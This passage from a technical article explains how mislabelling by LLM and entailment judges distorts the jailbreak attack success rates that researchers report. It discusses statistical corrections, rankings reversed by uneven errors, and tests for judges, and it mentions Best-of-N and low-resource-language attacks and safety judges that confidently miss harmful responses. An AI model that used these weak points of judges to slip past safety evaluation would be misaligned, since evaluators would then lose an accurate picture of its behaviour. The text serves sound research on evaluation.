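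False positives cause most of the error here because refusals outnumber compliant responses nine to one. At high true rates, missed compliance matters more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point where the two errors cancel, which for this judge is a true rate of 60%. The judge makes models below that rate look less safe than they are and models above it look safer.

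An attack success rate can be roughly correct even when some labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. On the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva, the figures Mu published for JailbreakBench's judge imply 30 false positives and 18 false negatives. The judge's labels would have given a rate of 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%, although about a third of the responses it flagged were not jailbreaks.

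### Correcting the rate

A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards. The formula above is the same as $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\theta$, so subtracting the FPR and dividing by the difference gives the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.225 - 0.15}{0.90 - 0.15} = 0.10$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It recovers exactly 10% only because the error rates are correct. The next table shows the corrected rate for the same observed 22.5% if the researcher uses a different FPR.

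| FPR used in the correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.6% |
| 0.10 | 15.6% |
| 0.15 | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | −3.8% |

Errors of this size are realistic when the error rates were measured on different text. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set the thresholds of six safety monitors to give a false positive rate of 5% on one set of responses. On the test responses, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 19.0%.

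Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid if compliance becomes more or less common, provided the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. That condition is hard to meet with an entailment judge. Its FPR is an average over stock refusals, explained refusals, warnings and safe alternatives, so it will differ for a chat model with a different mix of these, even if the judge's error rate on each type stays the same.

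A small labelled sample can also make the corrected rate less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen responses, of which 10 comply, and the researcher uses them to estimate the judge's error rates. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19% for the corrected rate, even with unlimited judge labels. Counting the 10 compliant responses without using the judge gives a narrower interval, about 4% to 16%.

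If the true rate is 10%, a judge with equal error rates on both classes must be right about 93% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat models' answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because it divides by their difference. With a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. If the two are equal, the judge's labels contain no information about compliance. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer transaction agents, notes that a reported failure rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate without human labels. A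 judge that never flags anything would report the same figure. An entailment judge that misses answers worded differently from the request could therefore report a 0% attack success rate for a dangerous model.

### How uneven errors reverse a ranking

Labelling errors can distort comparisons between models because refusal styles differ. A judge that relies on word overlap should make more false positives on refusals that restate the request, so it would inflate the reported attack success rate more for models that often refuse this way. In this example, the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 for both models.

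| | Model A, refuses tersely | Model B, restates requests when refusing |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of compliance | 10% | 5% |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Contribution of real compliance | 9.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Contribution of false positives | 1.8 points | 19.0 points |
| Observed ASR | 10.8% | 23.5% |

Model B complies half as often as model A, but labelling errors make its reported attack success rate more than twice as high. A larger test set would not correct this ranking and would only make it look more certain.

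Correcting both models with the same pair of error rates would make this worse. With the average FPR of 0.11, the corrected rates would be about 0% for model A and 16% for model B, a wider gap than before and still in the wrong direction. Using each model's own FPR recovers the true rates of 10% for model A and 5% for model B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points worse when Mistral Large judged the answers. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models made Gemma appear 33.0 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model changed the estimate to −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because the judge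 barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mistakes on one system are more often false positives. The paper also cites jailbreak research in which rule-based and GPT-4 judges often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for harm, an error that was rare on other models.

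The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in low-resource languages (those with little training data) had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge. If the second figure is roughly right, the keyword matcher's false positive rate on these responses was close to 1, whatever it was on ordinary English refusals.

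A judge's false positives especially inflate the reported success rate of attacks that make many attempts. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any of 50 responses, a judge with an FPR of 2% has a 64% chance of reporting success against a model that never complies, assuming independent errors. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which can sample up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This adjustment removes false positives but doesn't add back missed compliance, so in the opening example it would give 9% instead of 10%.

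### Combining the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is often a safer way to use an imperfect judge. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Let $h$ be the share of the labelled sample that people marked as compliance, $j_{\text{sample}}$ the judge's rate on that sample, and $j_{\text{all}}$ its rate on all the responses. The estimate is:

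$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. For the judge in the opening example, the best value is about 0.39. Suppose people mark 12 of 100 sampled responses as compliance, and the judge flags 26% of that sample but only 22.5% of all responses. The sample probably has a slightly higher compliance rate than the full set, so the estimate falls from 12% to 10.6%.

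*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, for any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate remains unbiased even if the judge is biased. A poor judge adds little precision. With 100 human labels and a true rate of 10%, the judge from the opening example would narrow the margin of error from about 5.9 points to 5.0, the same gain as adding roughly 40 human labels. If its FPR were 0.02, as it was on model A, the gain would equal adding roughly 260.

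Measured gains have also been modest when the judge is poor. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added 5,000 labels from GPT-4o mini to 200 human labels. The confidence interval narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080. *The RAT* attributes this small gain to the judge's high false positive rate.

PPI's main drawback is that it needs a separate random sample of human labels for each chat model. It also performs poorly when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

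*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate, TPR and FPR together, and restricts the two error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but reduces random variation. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it let the error rates vary with the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, as they usually are in jailbreak research.

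Sometimes a researcher only needs to show that a model complies less often than a set limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a limit on the compliance rate the judge reports, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. For the opening judge, a 10% limit on true compliance becomes a 22.5% limit on reported compliance. With 100 human labels (10 of them compliant) and 10,000 judge labels, the margin lowers this to about 16.7%. A model would have to comply with only about 2% of requests for its expected reported rate to fall that low, so researchers could use this judge to certify only very safe models.

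### A test for an entailment judge

The errors predicted for entailment judges are specific enough that researchers can test for them before relying on the final attack success rate. Researchers should choose the hypothesis and threshold using one set of responses and run the tests on another.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Response types | Have people label responses of every type from each chat model | A high error rate on any common type, or different FPRs for different models |
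| Overlap pairs | Write each refusal and each answer twice, once with the request's key words and once without | The label follows the repeated words |
| Negation pairs | Change only the negation in an answer, such as "Stir briefly" to "Do not overmix" | The label changes |
| Moved disclaimer | Put the same disclaimer before an answer, then after it | The label changes |
| Hypothesis wordings | Score the same responses with several hypotheses that mean the same | The ASR varies by more than the difference the study wants to report |
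| Checkpoints | Repeat the scoring with several entailment models | The ASR varies that much, or the ranking of chat models changes |
| Response removed | Replace each response with an empty or unrelated text | The judge still reports compliance, or its scores still predict the human labels |

The last test shows whether the judge's scores depend on the request in the hypothesis rather than on the response. The scores could seem accurate even without the responses if, for example, chat models comply more often with requests about fraud than about violence and the judge scores fraud hypotheses higher.

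The pairs can explain an error, but measuring how common it is requires real responses. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 50 refusals, its true FPR could be as high as 6%, which would add about six points to the ASR of a model that never complies. Ruling out an FPR above 1% takes about 300 refusals without an error.

The labelled sample must include responses that the judge did not flag. Without them, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, there is no way to estimate how much compliance the judge missed. That study's five-point scale could still be useful for labelling. It counts level 3 (partial compliance with caveats) and above as harmful, which is close to the definition of compliance used here. However, level 2 includes responses that give "incomplete information", so annotators would need a rule for partial answers, such as half a burglary plan.

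Who does the labelling also matters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the same set of judge scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowd workers'. Compliance is probably easier to label than summary quality, but researchers should still report who the annotators were and how often they agreed.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and stating whether the reported attack success rates are corrected for those errors. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the errors separately for each chat model and attack.

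### Using the judge as a first filter

An entailment judge could also sort responses using little compute and pass the difficult ones to a person or a better judge. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, similarly use a small refusal detector first and an 8-billion-parameter language model for disagreements. They count a response as refused if either classifier marks it as a refusal. That rule would be risky in a jailbreak study, because a plan with a disclaimer could trigger the refusal detector and count as safe.

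Sending only a filter's uncertain cases to a stronger judge assumes that the filter's mistakes have middling scores. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a commercial safety judge that sent 19.4% of responses to a stronger judge. The first judge confidently labelled 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) as safe, so they never reached the stronger judge. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut these misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses then went to the stronger judge, which removed most of the savings. The stronger judge might not have caught the misses even if it had received them. In a separate set of ten confident misses that people had labelled harmful, no language-model judge caught more than one.

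An entailment judge may well have the same weakness. A refusal that repeats most of the hypothesis could get a confident entailment score, and a recipe that never mentions pancakes could get a confident neutral score, so neither would reach the second stage.

A better design is to check every response that the filter flags, plus a random sample of the rest. In the opening example, people would check the 225 flagged responses and find the 90 that comply. The 775 unflagged responses contain 10 more that comply, and people would estimate that number by checking a random 100 of the 775. These 325 labels would give a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points for the 1,000 responses, compared with about 2.7 points if people labelled 325 of the 1,000 at random. The estimate doesn't depend on error rates from other text or on the entailment scores being well calibrated.

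*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme, which chooses between cheap and expensive automatic judges for each item and concentrates human labels where the most uncertainty remains. But *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their cost. The simple version also suits an entailment judge with unknown error rates, because the human labels reveal those rates.
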